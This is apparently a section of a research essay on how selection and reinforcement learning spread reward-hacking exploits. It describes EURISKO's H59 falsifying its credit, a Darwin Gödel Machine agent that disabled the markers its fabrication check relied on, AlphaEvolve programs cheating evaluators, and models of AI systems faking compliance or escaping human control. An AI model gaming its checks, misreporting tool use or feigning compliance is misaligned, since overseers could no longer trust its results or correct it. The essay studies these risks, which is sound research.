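*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name whose heuristics, or rules of thumb, proposed new ideas in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. The heuristics could also create, change and delete other heuristics. Each had a number called its Worth, which reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred to run heuristics of higher Worth.

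One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth close to the maximum of 999. Lenat couldn't see why. He eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it gained credit without contributing to the discovery.

Unlike the deletion of the target files, this raised H59's own score and not its rivals'. It was also close to wireheading, because H59 falsified the record that determined its Worth, whereas the empty list only exploited a gap in the tests. H59 could do this because EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code. That also made the problem hard to repair, since the heuristics could change any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it.

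Another heuristic arose during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". According to this heuristic, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. It was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first that EURISKO eliminated, which ended the problem.

H59 protected itself under the scoring, while the heuristic for deleting machine-made heuristics deleted itself. Neither outcome depended on whether the heuristic helped make discoveries. The second outcome did depend on luck. If EURISKO had reached that heuristic last, it would already have deleted every other machine-made heuristic. A version that exempted itself would not have been deleted this way.

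EURISKO's heuristics partly guided its own variation, so it isn't a pure case of selection without planning. When changing "and" to "or" in one heuristic turned out badly, EURISKO created new heuristics against such changes. In a simulation of competing animals, evolution made almost no progress with random mutations but was rapid when heuristics guided them. While EURISKO was designing fleets for a war game, Lenat also went through the results every morning, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding ones he liked. H59 is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, since guided variation may have produced it. It is better evidence for premise 3, because however H59 arose, its Worth rose due to the credit it had collected, which required no forecast.

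### How much the anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues asked on mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only two of its four categories cover exploits, one for badly specified fitness functions and one for bugs in software or hardware. The other two cover legitimate solutions that surprised the researchers and similarities to living things. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection can't show how often evolution produces exploits.

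A collection of the most dramatic cases probably makes exploits look more common than they are, but researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, which hides exploits. Lehman and colleagues think that digital evolution probably surprises its users most often because they selected for something other than what they intended. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and they suggest a survey of how often such surprises occur.

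Premise 2 requires only cases in which blind variation reached an exploit, not a rate, and the collection has plenty from unrelated systems. Some exploits appeared suspiciously early. Robert Feldt evolved a controller to bring aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier and expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the pilot.

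There is less evidence for premise 3, because most of the anecdotes describe a winner without details of how its share of the population grew. Ofria's organisms are the best case, since copying rates rose while he was trying to stop them. The deleted files are a warning against relying on scores alone, which would have suggested that an exploit had spread when it had no advantage.

The collection also has a good deal of evidence that exploits don't always last. Researchers noticed them and changed the scoring, which often worked, as it did for Sims and eventually for Ofria. In another experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Safe and poisonous items always alternated, so the networks ignored the food and switched between eating and refusing. Randomising the order solved the problem. In these cases premise 4 was false, because a person who wanted something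 else exerted the stronger selection.

Fixing the scoring function doesn't always stop the exploitation. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

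Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a national tournament of a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. One rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to remove its advantages, but the changes opened new loopholes, and EURISKO won again in 1982. Its earlier ships had been slow and heavily armoured, while most of the new ones were fast and had no armour. This was an exploit from the point of view of the organisers, who had meant to simulate a space navy, but not from Lenat's, since he wanted to win.

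A trait can also survive a change of scoring because variation can't easily remove it. In Aevol, a digital evolution system, organisms could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. Researchers kept this penalty small until secretion had evolved and then increased it. Most populations quickly lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes vital for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one would probably destroy the other. Secretion was a form of cooperation rather than an exploit, but an exploit that shared code with a useful function could survive a correction to the scoring in the same way.

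### When a language model writes the variants

Newer systems still vary programs and select them by score, but a language model writes the variants. The model can read the program it is changing and a description of the problem, so its changes are far from random.

In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this kind, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. Language models write changes to the program, the evaluation function scores them, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for days. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. They found new results and published several papers. The study also describes reward hacking as "a frequent failure pattern" but gives no rate.

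In one experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list that had its own definition of length. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, which is much the same protection that Lenat eventually gave part of EURISKO's code. This exploit didn't have to modify it, because when an evaluator measures the length of a list supplied by the program it is scoring, that program can determine the result.

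The system's designers had collected common exploits and built an automatic critic that checks whether an experiment is open to them before it starts. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critic caught the common exploits effectively, but that others still emerged during the search. One mathematician said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Users therefore tended to run a short experiment, look at what it produced, change the evaluation and start again. Like Sims and Ofria, they were making repairs by hand, but they repeated the process much faster.

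Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, lists three risks:

| Exploit | Suggested repair |
|---|---|
| The search raises one part of a combined score and ignores the rest | Reduce the weight of that part, using trial runs to adjust it |
| The search breaks a constraint because the penalty is too small | Increase the penalty substantially, and if necessary state that such solutions are invalid whatever their score |
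| The search finds inputs that make the evaluator return scores that are too high | Make the evaluation deterministic, and check the winners on data that the search has not used |

If a program's total is its score minus w times a penalty for breaking constraints, a violation raises the total whenever it adds more than w times its penalty to the score. For example, a violation that adds 10 points and has a penalty of 1 raises the total for any w below 10. Google Cloud advises users to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see, and to be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer in advance.

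*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to programs that write code. It starts with one coding agent, a language model together with the software that lets it edit files and run commands. The model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and another model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement. The agent rewrites its own software accordingly, and the system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on a standard coding test, up from 20 percent. On a different test that had played no part in its selection, it scored 28.9 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent, so at least some of the improvement was real.

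In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't fabricate their use of tools. The language model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything. To detect this, the software inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. The maximum score was 2.0.

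Agent 96 reached 1.67 without exploiting the check, through changes such as removing claims about tools from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still invented results. Despite an instruction not to change the markers that the check relied on, its code had replaced them with a tidier record of the same information, so the check found nothing. A programmer might make this kind of change without thinking about the check.

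The checking code was hidden from the agents while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see this code, but don't report how much more frequent. Informed variation probably finds exploits more often when the information includes how the scoring works, since random mutation could never use that information.

A top score also doesn't guarantee that an exploit will spread in such a system. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to pick an agent as a parent if it has a high score, and less likely the more working offspring it already has. Under the published formula, an agent that solves 50 percent of the problems is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20 percent, if neither has any offspring. Once the better agent has nine working offspring and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely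 to be picked. The main experiments also barred agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, since they had nothing left to improve. If the same rule applied in the experiment on invented tool use, agent 114 could have no descendants, because its exploit had earned it a perfect score. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the productivity of whole family lines, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An exploit would then spread only if it also raised the measured performance of an agent's descendants.

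## Selection at a second level: addiction, selfish genes and developers' choices

Premise 4, that no stronger selection works against an exploit, did not hold for Sims and Ofria, who noticed the exploits and changed the scoring. Natural selection can also work against an exploit, even if nobody notices it. An animal's reward is a proxy score, because pleasure and pain steer the animal towards behaviour that helped its ancestors to reproduce. An animal that gets its pleasure from a drug exploits that reward and may leave fewer offspring as a result.

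Tomasik (2014) therefore calls wireheading "evolutionarily maladaptive". Drug addicts who care more about the next dose than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. Tomasik argues that if a drug is common enough where a species lives, evolution will eventually favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. Boredom may protect animals in a similar way. A learner that never tires of one source of reward could keep using it until it dies of thirst, so selection should favour rewards that weaken with repetition.

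The *inner reward* is the score a learner is trained on, and it changes the learner's behaviour many times during its life. The *outer score* determines which learners leave successors, and for an animal it is the number of surviving offspring. A rat that presses a button to stimulate its own brain has a high inner reward and a low outer score, but the offspring it fails to have don't affect its learning. Outer selection can make such rats rarer in later generations, but it doesn't change the behaviour of an individual rat. An exploit may therefore last for the whole life of every learner that finds it and still be rare in the population.

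This protection takes many generations to develop and requires inherited differences in how rewarding animals find the drug, so it does little against a new drug. Tomasik mentions junk food, video games and sex with birth control as pleasures that no longer go together with survival or reproduction. He is unsure how much selection explains the rarity of wireheading in animals, because most animals wouldn't know how to fake their rewards.

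### Reward functions that evolved

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated both levels at once. Their agents are discs that drive around a walled area and gain energy by touching food. Moving costs energy, and an agent at full force burns roughly three times as much as one that stands still. Agents with little energy are more likely to die and less likely to reproduce. During its life, each agent learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

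w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used).

A child inherits its parent's two weights with small random changes, but nothing its parent learned. The program never specifies that food is good. An agent with a negative food weight would learn to avoid food and would probably starve.

The weights started close to zero, and each of the five runs lasted 300 to 400 generations. The food weight became positive in all five, usually above 4, so births and deaths alone had produced a reward that trained agents to eat.

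Kanagawa and Doya expected the movement weight to become negative, as a kind of fatigue that saves energy. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. An agent with a positive weight gets reward for moving around, whether or not it finds food. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this helps newborn agents, which have learned nothing yet and seldom meet food, to start exploring. The same reward can make an experienced agent waste energy. If the guess is right, outer selection kept the flawed reward because the early benefit outweighed the wasted energy.

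Outer selection can correct an inner reward only to the extent that differences in that reward affect survival, so it also did little when survival was easy. In a smaller area with the same food supply, agents ate about four and a half times as much. The food weight rarely became large there, and the movement weight showed no clear tendency. When the food supply moved from corner to corner of a larger area, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

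### A gene that spreads while it harms its carriers

Selection among the genes inside an animal can also override selection among animals. Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, and each egg or sperm normally receives one of the two at random. A gene with one copy in a parent therefore has a 50 percent chance of reaching each offspring, and it can usually become more common only by helping its carriers have more offspring. In *meiotic drive*, a gene reaches more than half of a carrier's offspring, often by disabling the sperm that lack it. Such a gene can spread without benefiting its carrier, as *How driving endonuclease genes can be used to combat pests* explains for a related kind of gene. Biologists call these genes selfish, though genes have no motives. The comparison with exploits is imperfect because evolution has no intended goal, but it is useful because the gene gains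 copies without helping the animal reproduce.

The best-known example is the t-haplotype of the house mouse, a large block of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit as a unit. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. Early in sperm development, the block's genes make products that can affect both kinds of sperm. These products disrupt a protein that controls the beating of the sperm's tail. Later, the sperm with the t-haplotype make a resistant version of this protein, which stays mostly inside them and partly restores their swimming. The other sperm swim badly, so 90 to 100 percent of the male's offspring inherit the block. Females pass it on to the normal half of their offspring, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*.

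Most versions of the t-haplotype also carry a mutation that is harmless in a single dose and lethal in a double dose. A simple model shows how such a gene can spread. Suppose that carriers of both sexes pass it on with probability k, and let q be the share of eggs and sperm that contain it. If mating is random, a fraction q² of embryos have two copies and die, and 2q(1 − q) have one. The share of survivors with one copy is therefore 2q(1 − q)/(1 − q²), which simplifies to 2q/(1 + q). Since these carriers put the gene into a fraction k of their eggs and sperm, the share in the next generation is

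q′ = 2kq / (1 + q).

While the gene is rare, 1 + q is close to 1, so its frequency is multiplied by about 2k each generation. It therefore invades whenever k is above one-half, even though two copies kill. It stops spreading when 1 + q = 2k, so it settles at

q = 2k − 1.

With k = 0.9, a gene that starts in one in 1,000 eggs and sperm rises above 40 percent in the twelfth generation and settles at 80 percent, where it kills 64 percent of embryos (0.8²). With k = 0.6, it settles at 20 percent and kills 4 percent of embryos. As k approaches 1, it kills nearly all of them.

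Selection against the gene is weakest when the gene is rare and would be easiest to eliminate, because nearly all its early carriers have a single copy. *Engineering drive–selection balance for localized population suppression with neutral dynamics* notes that selection against a gene of this kind is proportional to its frequency.

An experiment with fruit flies supports the idea that a driving gene can settle at an intermediate frequency. *A homing suppression gene drive with multiplexed gRNAs* describes two cages, averaging about 4,000 flies per generation, in which some flies carried a driving gene engineered to suppress the population. Carriers made up 8.8 percent of the flies in one cage at the start and 41 percent in the other. Both shares rose to about 63 percent, and the equilibrium may be at that level or somewhat higher.

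### Why the mouse gene is rarer than the model predicts

The formula 2k − 1 overstates the harm in mice because only males drive. If sperm carry the gene with probability k and eggs with probability one-half, the same reasoning gives the share of adults that carry it as

1 − √((1 − k)/k).

For k = 0.9, two-thirds of adults would be carriers and 20 percent of embryos would die. But Presgraves and colleagues put the share of carriers in real populations between zero and about 30 percent. *Genomic resources for wild populations of the house mouse* likewise describes carriers as rare despite the gene's huge advantage in transmission.

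Embryo deaths don't explain this gap, since the model already includes them. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that litters were about 40 percent smaller when both parents were carriers, with four pups instead of seven. That is close to the 45 percent loss the model predicts for such a pair when k = 0.9. The study found no further loss of fertility in pairs that mated only with each other.

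A likelier explanation is that a driving male disables about half of his own sperm. This should matter little if the female mates only with him, but it puts him at a disadvantage if she also mates with other males. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links a decline of the t-haplotype in a wild population to females mating with more than one male. Even so, the t-haplotype has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years. Selection among mice seems to have kept it fairly rare without removing it.

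Selection elsewhere in the genome can also oppose drive. When a driving gene kills an embryo, the embryo's other genes are lost too, so a mutation that stops the drive, called a suppressor, can spread. Presgraves and colleagues describe an example in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, in which a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are daughters. Another gene, *Nmy*, restores the normal sex ratio by producing small RNA molecules that silence *Dox*. *Nmy* began as a copy of *Dox*, and in several other species the suppressor also derives from the driver it opposes.

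Nobody knows what fraction of driving genes are suppressed in this way. Presgraves and colleagues describe some that settle at an equilibrium, some that suppressors silence before they take over, and some that spread to every member of a species, leaving no competing version. Biologists easily notice an active driver that skews the sex ratio, but a suppressed one has no visible effect until someone crosses its carriers with a population that lacks the suppressor. The known cases are therefore a biased sample. Suppression may also be temporary, since a silenced driver sometimes changes so that it can drive again.

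Extensive surveys have found no well-established suppressor of the mouse t-haplotype, though there has been plenty of time for one to evolve. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why suppressors evolve readily against some drivers but not others. Premise 2 is that variation will eventually produce an exploit, but it won't necessarily produce the remedy too.

### When an outer score can correct an inner one

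*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, argues that outer selection can serve as a general check on faulty inner rewards. In Gwern's account, many systems have a fast inner process that learns efficiently but may learn the wrong thing, and a slow outer process that selects on results. For example, a company may steer its staff by internal figures such as the number of daily users. If those figures rise while the company loses money, it eventually goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy provides very little information to learn from, because it is a single yes-or-no verdict on millions of decisions, but a company can't avoid it by improving its internal figures.

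The essay's clearest example in AI is 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play a team game of capture the flag. Within each match, the agents learned from internal rewards based on points for events such as capturing a flag. Points come often enough to learn from, but an agent can collect many of them while its team loses. After each set of matches, the system therefore replaced agents that performed badly with copies of agents that won, and altered the copies' internal rewards. An agent whose rewards taught it to collect points but lose would tend to disappear, along with those rewards.

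This worked because the agents differed from one another, the system selected among them often, and the outer score was winning, which the designers wanted. The survivors could also be copied exactly. Gwern argues that companies lack this last advantage. They differ and go bankrupt, but a successful company can't reproduce itself the way a bacterium can, so its good practices don't take over the economy. Selection works even less well on whole cultures. They rarely die out, their practices change quickly in the meantime, and their survival has little to do with whether any particular belief is true, so selection can't remove errors as fast as new ones appear.

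Mice vary and reproduce all the time, so selection among them is frequent, but the mouse t-haplotype shows that even frequent selection may not be enough to stop an exploit. Only male carriers pass the t-haplotype to more than half of their offspring, yet while it is rare, this advantage can raise its frequency by 40 to 50 percent in a generation. Embryos with two copies die, but at that stage there are too few of them to stop the spread. To stop an exploit, selection at the outer level therefore has to outweigh what the exploit gains at the inner level between one round of outer selection and the next.

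### Developers and users as an outer check

AI developers choose which trained models to release and build on, and users choose which ones to pay for. These choices are selection too, and they could make premise 4 false for AI systems. Models meet the copying condition better than companies do, because their parameters can be copied exactly.

Variation is less certain, because if a developer trains every candidate against the same flawed tests, all of them may have the same exploit, and choosing among them won't remove it. Selection is also slow compared with training. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) estimates that one cycle of training and deployment takes between three months and a year. As a hypothetical example, if each training update raises the odds of an exploit by 1 percent, 1,000 updates will raise them about 21,000-fold before anyone chooses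 between finished models.

The hardest condition to meet is that the outer score must be nearer to the goal than the inner one. A user who can't tell a working program from one that merely passes its tests will reward both. Lo and Zhao show how much can go wrong when people judge AI systems imperfectly. In their model, people restrict the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed, meaning that the systems put all their resources into their own replication. There are four types:

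- A compliant system gives up a fraction c of its resources to do something useful for people.
- A self-directed system does nothing for people and risks the penalty.
- A display system is also self-directed, but spends resources on looking compliant and always passes inspection.
- An escape system spends resources on copying itself outside human control.

The penalty is the fraction of its copies that a system loses if people judge it self-directed. In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance uses 10 percent of a system's resources, display uses 15 percent and escape uses 20 percent. People misjudge compliant and openly self-directed systems 10 percent of the time. The table shows how fast each type multiplies, relative to a self-directed system with no penalty.

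| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

When the penalty is weak, open self-direction is the best strategy. A strong penalty removes the advantage of self-direction, but it also falls on compliant systems that people misjudge, so display does better than compliance. Compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56.

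The upper limit depends on how accurate people's judgements are and how much it costs to fake compliance. If c is the cost of compliance, d the cost of the cheaper of display and escape, and ε the error rate, the limit is

(d − c) / (ε(1 − c)).

With an error rate of 5 percent, the limit is above 1, so in the example no penalty is too strong. But if display takes less effort than compliance, the limit is negative and no penalty makes selection favour compliance. This second case is worrying because many exploits take less effort than honest work, as returning an empty list is easier than sorting one. If the people who choose between models also miss such an exploit, their choices favour it, and premise 4 holds. However, the numbers in the example are illustrative, and no real display would pass every inspection.

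Users can also reward good behaviour instead of punishing bad behaviour. In another part of the model, they give extra resources to a helpful system with probability s and to an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The extra is worth a fraction B of what a self-directed system normally produces, and being helpful again costs a fraction c. Selection favours being helpful all the time if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

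If the extra reward adds 20 percent and helpfulness takes away 10 percent, users have to reward the right systems at least 75 percent of the time. If they reward both kinds equally often, selection never favours helpfulness, even if it makes people richer and more able to support AI. This is because unhelpful systems share in that support without the loss that comes with being helpful.

### Selection among copies of one agent

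Outer selection can also act on copies of a single agent. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that must sometimes choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, a user may ask an assistant to send a document to someone who isn't authorised to read it. The model makes three assumptions:

1. The situation and the choice that people reward vary independently from one generation to the next, and the agent's actions don't influence which choice people reward.
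2. In any generation, people reward the same choice for every copy. Each copy that made this choice produces m new copies, and every other copy produces none.
3. There are so many copies that chance plays no part in how they divide between the two choices.

Suppose people reward completing the task in a fraction p of generations, and a fraction f of the copies complete it. The population is multiplied by mf when people reward the task and by m(1 − f) when they reward the rule. Its average logarithmic growth is therefore

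ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = p. If people reward the task 80 percent of the time, the fastest-growing population has 80 percent of its copies completing the task and 20 percent following the rule. A population that always completes the task dies out the first time people reward the rule, after five generations on average.

This outer check is severe, but it eliminates rule-breaking only if people never reward it. Otherwise, it favours breaking the rule exactly as often as people reward doing so. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, selection favours copies that always complete them, even when that means breaking the rule.

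The result also depends heavily on the second assumption. Brennan and colleagues note that if each copy instead faced its own independent verdict, always completing the task would be best, since it would succeed 80 percent of the time. If the verdict were common to all copies in half the generations, the best share would be 88 percent. Customers who judge their own copies separately and object one time in five would therefore not select against rule-breaking, while a regulator that withdrew every copy at once would be a much stronger check.

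Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators or exploit imperfect reward models. It therefore can't show that outer selection would stop an exploit that works on people as well as on tests. It covers only cases where people's verdicts are accurate and the agent can't affect them, conditions that favour the outer check.

Brennan and colleagues also ask how long good conduct lasts if training later rewards only completed tasks. They consider an agent that learns by counting how often people reward each choice in a given situation. If people have rewarded the rule 100 times and the task never, the agent needs 100 contrary experiences before it breaks the rule half the time. The first violation comes much sooner, and is more likely than not within 12 checks if someone checks one decision each time the situation arises. An agent that gives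 recent experience more weight can lose its good conduct faster. One that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result breaks the rule at least half the time after no more than seven contrary experiences, however long its earlier training.

Small neural networks behaved much the same way. Networks that learned to predict which choice people would reward, and kept training on their whole history, broke the rule about 12 percent of the time after 21 contrary experiences per situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest experience broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four.

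Lo and Zhao find a similar loss in whole populations once people stop selecting for helpfulness. If being helpful uses 5 percent of a system's resources in each cycle, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in 50 cycles. The effect of choosing carefully among models before release may therefore wear off if later training or competition rewards something else.

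## How far reinforcement learning is a form of selection

Developers who choose among finished models are selecting in the ordinary sense, because they keep some and discard others. Training a single model is less obviously selection, but Premise 5 is that it also acts as selection on exploits, so the results about invasion and stability apply to it too. Training matches selection exactly under one simple learning rule but only partly under the methods used for language models, and the differences affect which exploits spread and how fast.

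### A learning rule that follows the replicator equation

In the 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed a model of learning by trial and error. In a simple version, the learner has a probability for each action. After acting, it moves the probability of that action towards 1 by a fraction proportional to the reward, and shrinks the other probabilities by the same fraction. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that in the limit of very small, frequent steps such a learner follows the replicator equation, with the probability of an action in place of a type's share of the population.

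Two actions are enough to see why. Let e be the probability of the exploit, r_E and r_H the rewards for exploiting and for honest work, and a a small step size. With probability e the learner exploits, and e rises by a·r_E·(1 − e). With probability 1 − e it works honestly, and e falls by a·r_H·e. The average change is

a·e(1 − e)(r_E − r_H),

which is the replicator equation for two types, multiplied by the step size.

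If the steps are large, this learner can lose an exploit by chance, much as a small population can. Suppose the exploit starts with a probability of 0.001 and each honest action reduces that probability by 10 percent. The learner then has about a 99 percent chance of never trying the exploit. If each honest action reduces the probability by only 0.01 percent, the chance of never trying it is about 1 in 22,000.

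### What an ordinary policy gradient does instead

A language model's network gives each action a number called a logit, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A policy gradient changes the probabilities indirectly, by changing the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

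Suppose there are two actions, each with its own logit. The average reward is e·r_E + (1 − e)·r_H. Raising the exploit's logit increases this at the rate e(1 − e)(r_E − r_H), and raising the honest logit decreases it at the same rate. The log-odds of the exploit, ln(e/(1 − e)), are equal to the difference between the two logits, so they grow at

2e(1 − e)(r_E − r_H).

Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of the exploit grow at r_E − r_H, the difference between its reward and that of the alternative. An exploit with the higher reward therefore spreads under both selection and reinforcement learning. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) uses an equivalent equation for a population of learners that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the learners meet at random, they all end up defecting, as they also would under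 the replicator equation.

When the exploit is rare, its log-odds grow much more slowly in reinforcement learning than under the replicator equation. At e = 0.001, the factor 2e(1 − e) is about 0.002, so growth is about 500 times slower. A policy that exploits once in 1,000 attempts produces very few examples for the update to strengthen, whereas in a population every exploiter reproduces in each generation, so even a rare type multiplies at its full rate.

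The table shows how long each stage takes when the exploit earns 1.2 and honest work earns 1.0.

| Exploit's probability | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 12 | 2,262 |
| 1% to 50% | 23 | 270 |
| 50% to 99% | 23 | 270 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 12 | 2,262 |

The policy gradient takes about 73 times as long as selection does to reach 50 percent, and it spends nearly nine-tenths of that time getting from 0.1 to 1 percent. It is just as slow to remove the last of the honest work.

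When there are more than two actions, a rare exploit can even become rarer while it has the highest reward. Suppose a policy fails 49.9 percent of the time and earns 0, works honestly 50 percent of the time and earns 1, and exploits 0.1 percent of the time and earns 1.2. Each action's logit grows at a rate equal to the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This rate is about 0.25 for honest work and 0.0007 for the exploit, so training mostly replaces failure with honest work. When failures have fallen to 1 percent, the exploit has dropped from 0.1 percent to 0.02 percent. Under the replicator equation, it would have risen to 0.5 percent by that point.

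Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that exact gradient ascent of this kind eventually eliminates every option that earns less than the best one, so the exploit still takes over. In the example, though, the exploit needs over 200 times as long to rise from 0.02 to 50 percent as training took to reduce failures to 1 percent. A real training run could easily end before then. Premise 3 is therefore less reliable for a policy gradient than for a population, at least while the exploit is rare.

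Developers often train language models with a variant called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of seven equally rewarded honest responses and one exploit, the exploit's adjusted reward is about 2.6 whether it earned 20 percent or 2 percent more than the others. In a population, an exploit with a small advantage spreads slowly, but GRPO largely removes this effect once it has sampled the exploit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO without noise as "pure selection", but the fitness in its equation contains each response type's own probability, so rare types are still at a disadvantage.

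Two methods restore the replicator form. The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the logits. In the two-action case this cancels the factor 2e(1 − e) and leaves the reward gap. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gets the same effect by changing one line of the algorithm, so that an action's advantage goes to its logit without passing through the softmax.

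Hennes and colleagues wanted agents that adapt when an opponent changes. In their coin-matching example, the opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails from then on. By then, an ordinary policy gradient has made tails so improbable that it is slow to switch. When they added a third action that always lost, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation stayed constant.

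The faster response to rare actions makes training noisier, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. An action with a probability of 0.001 appears in one sample in 1,000, so its update has to be 1,000 times as large when it does. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the replicator equation throughout but calls it an idealised simplification, because most training uses the ordinary gradient.

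### When correct and hacked responses earn the same reward

Many language models are trained with a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, so a wrong answer that it accepts earns the same reward as a correct one. The replicator equation would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out what a policy gradient does to that ratio.

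They divide responses into correct ones, hacked ones (accepted but wrong) and rejected ones, with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so the acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, which is also the average reward. The hacked share of accepted responses is q = p_H/p.

The simplest case has one response of each kind, each with its own logit. The correct response's logit grows at p_G(1 − p) and the hacked one's at p_H(1 − p). The log-odds of hacked to correct responses therefore grow at

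(1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

The hacked share grows only if it is already above half, and shrinks if it is below. The table shows three runs from an acceptance rate of 50 percent to 99 percent.

| Correct and hacked at the start | Policy gradient at 99% acceptance | Replicator equation at 99% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 17% and 82% | 40% and 59% |
| 25% and 25% | 49.5% and 49.5% | 49.5% and 49.5% |
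| 30% and 20% | 82% and 17% | 59% and 40% |

In the first row, correctness falls although the reward nearly doubles. Barzdukas and colleagues proved more generally that, among options tied for the highest reward, a policy gradient makes the more probable one gain on the less probable one, whereas the natural gradient keeps their ratio fixed. Because a policy gradient favours whatever is already common, it protects a mostly honest model from rare hacks but makes a mostly dishonest one worse.

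This protection depends on each response having its own logit. In a neural network all responses share parameters, so Moya and colleagues derived an equation for the general case. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely fastest. The gradient of the average reward is

g = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_G + q·s_H − s_N],

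so training moves towards both kinds of accepted response, in proportion to how common they are, and away from rejected ones. The log-odds of hacked to correct responses grow at (s_H − s_G)·g, which can be rearranged as

p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The first term in the brackets is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacked responses over correct ones. For example, a program written with attention to the visible tests is more likely to pass them. If training strengthens that attention, it may favour programs that do nothing except pass the tests. Leakage can also be negative, which works against hacks.

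The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. The accepted responses include hacks, which shift the update in their own direction, and this effect grows with their share. In the three-response case, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the two terms cancel at the threshold, q = 1/2.

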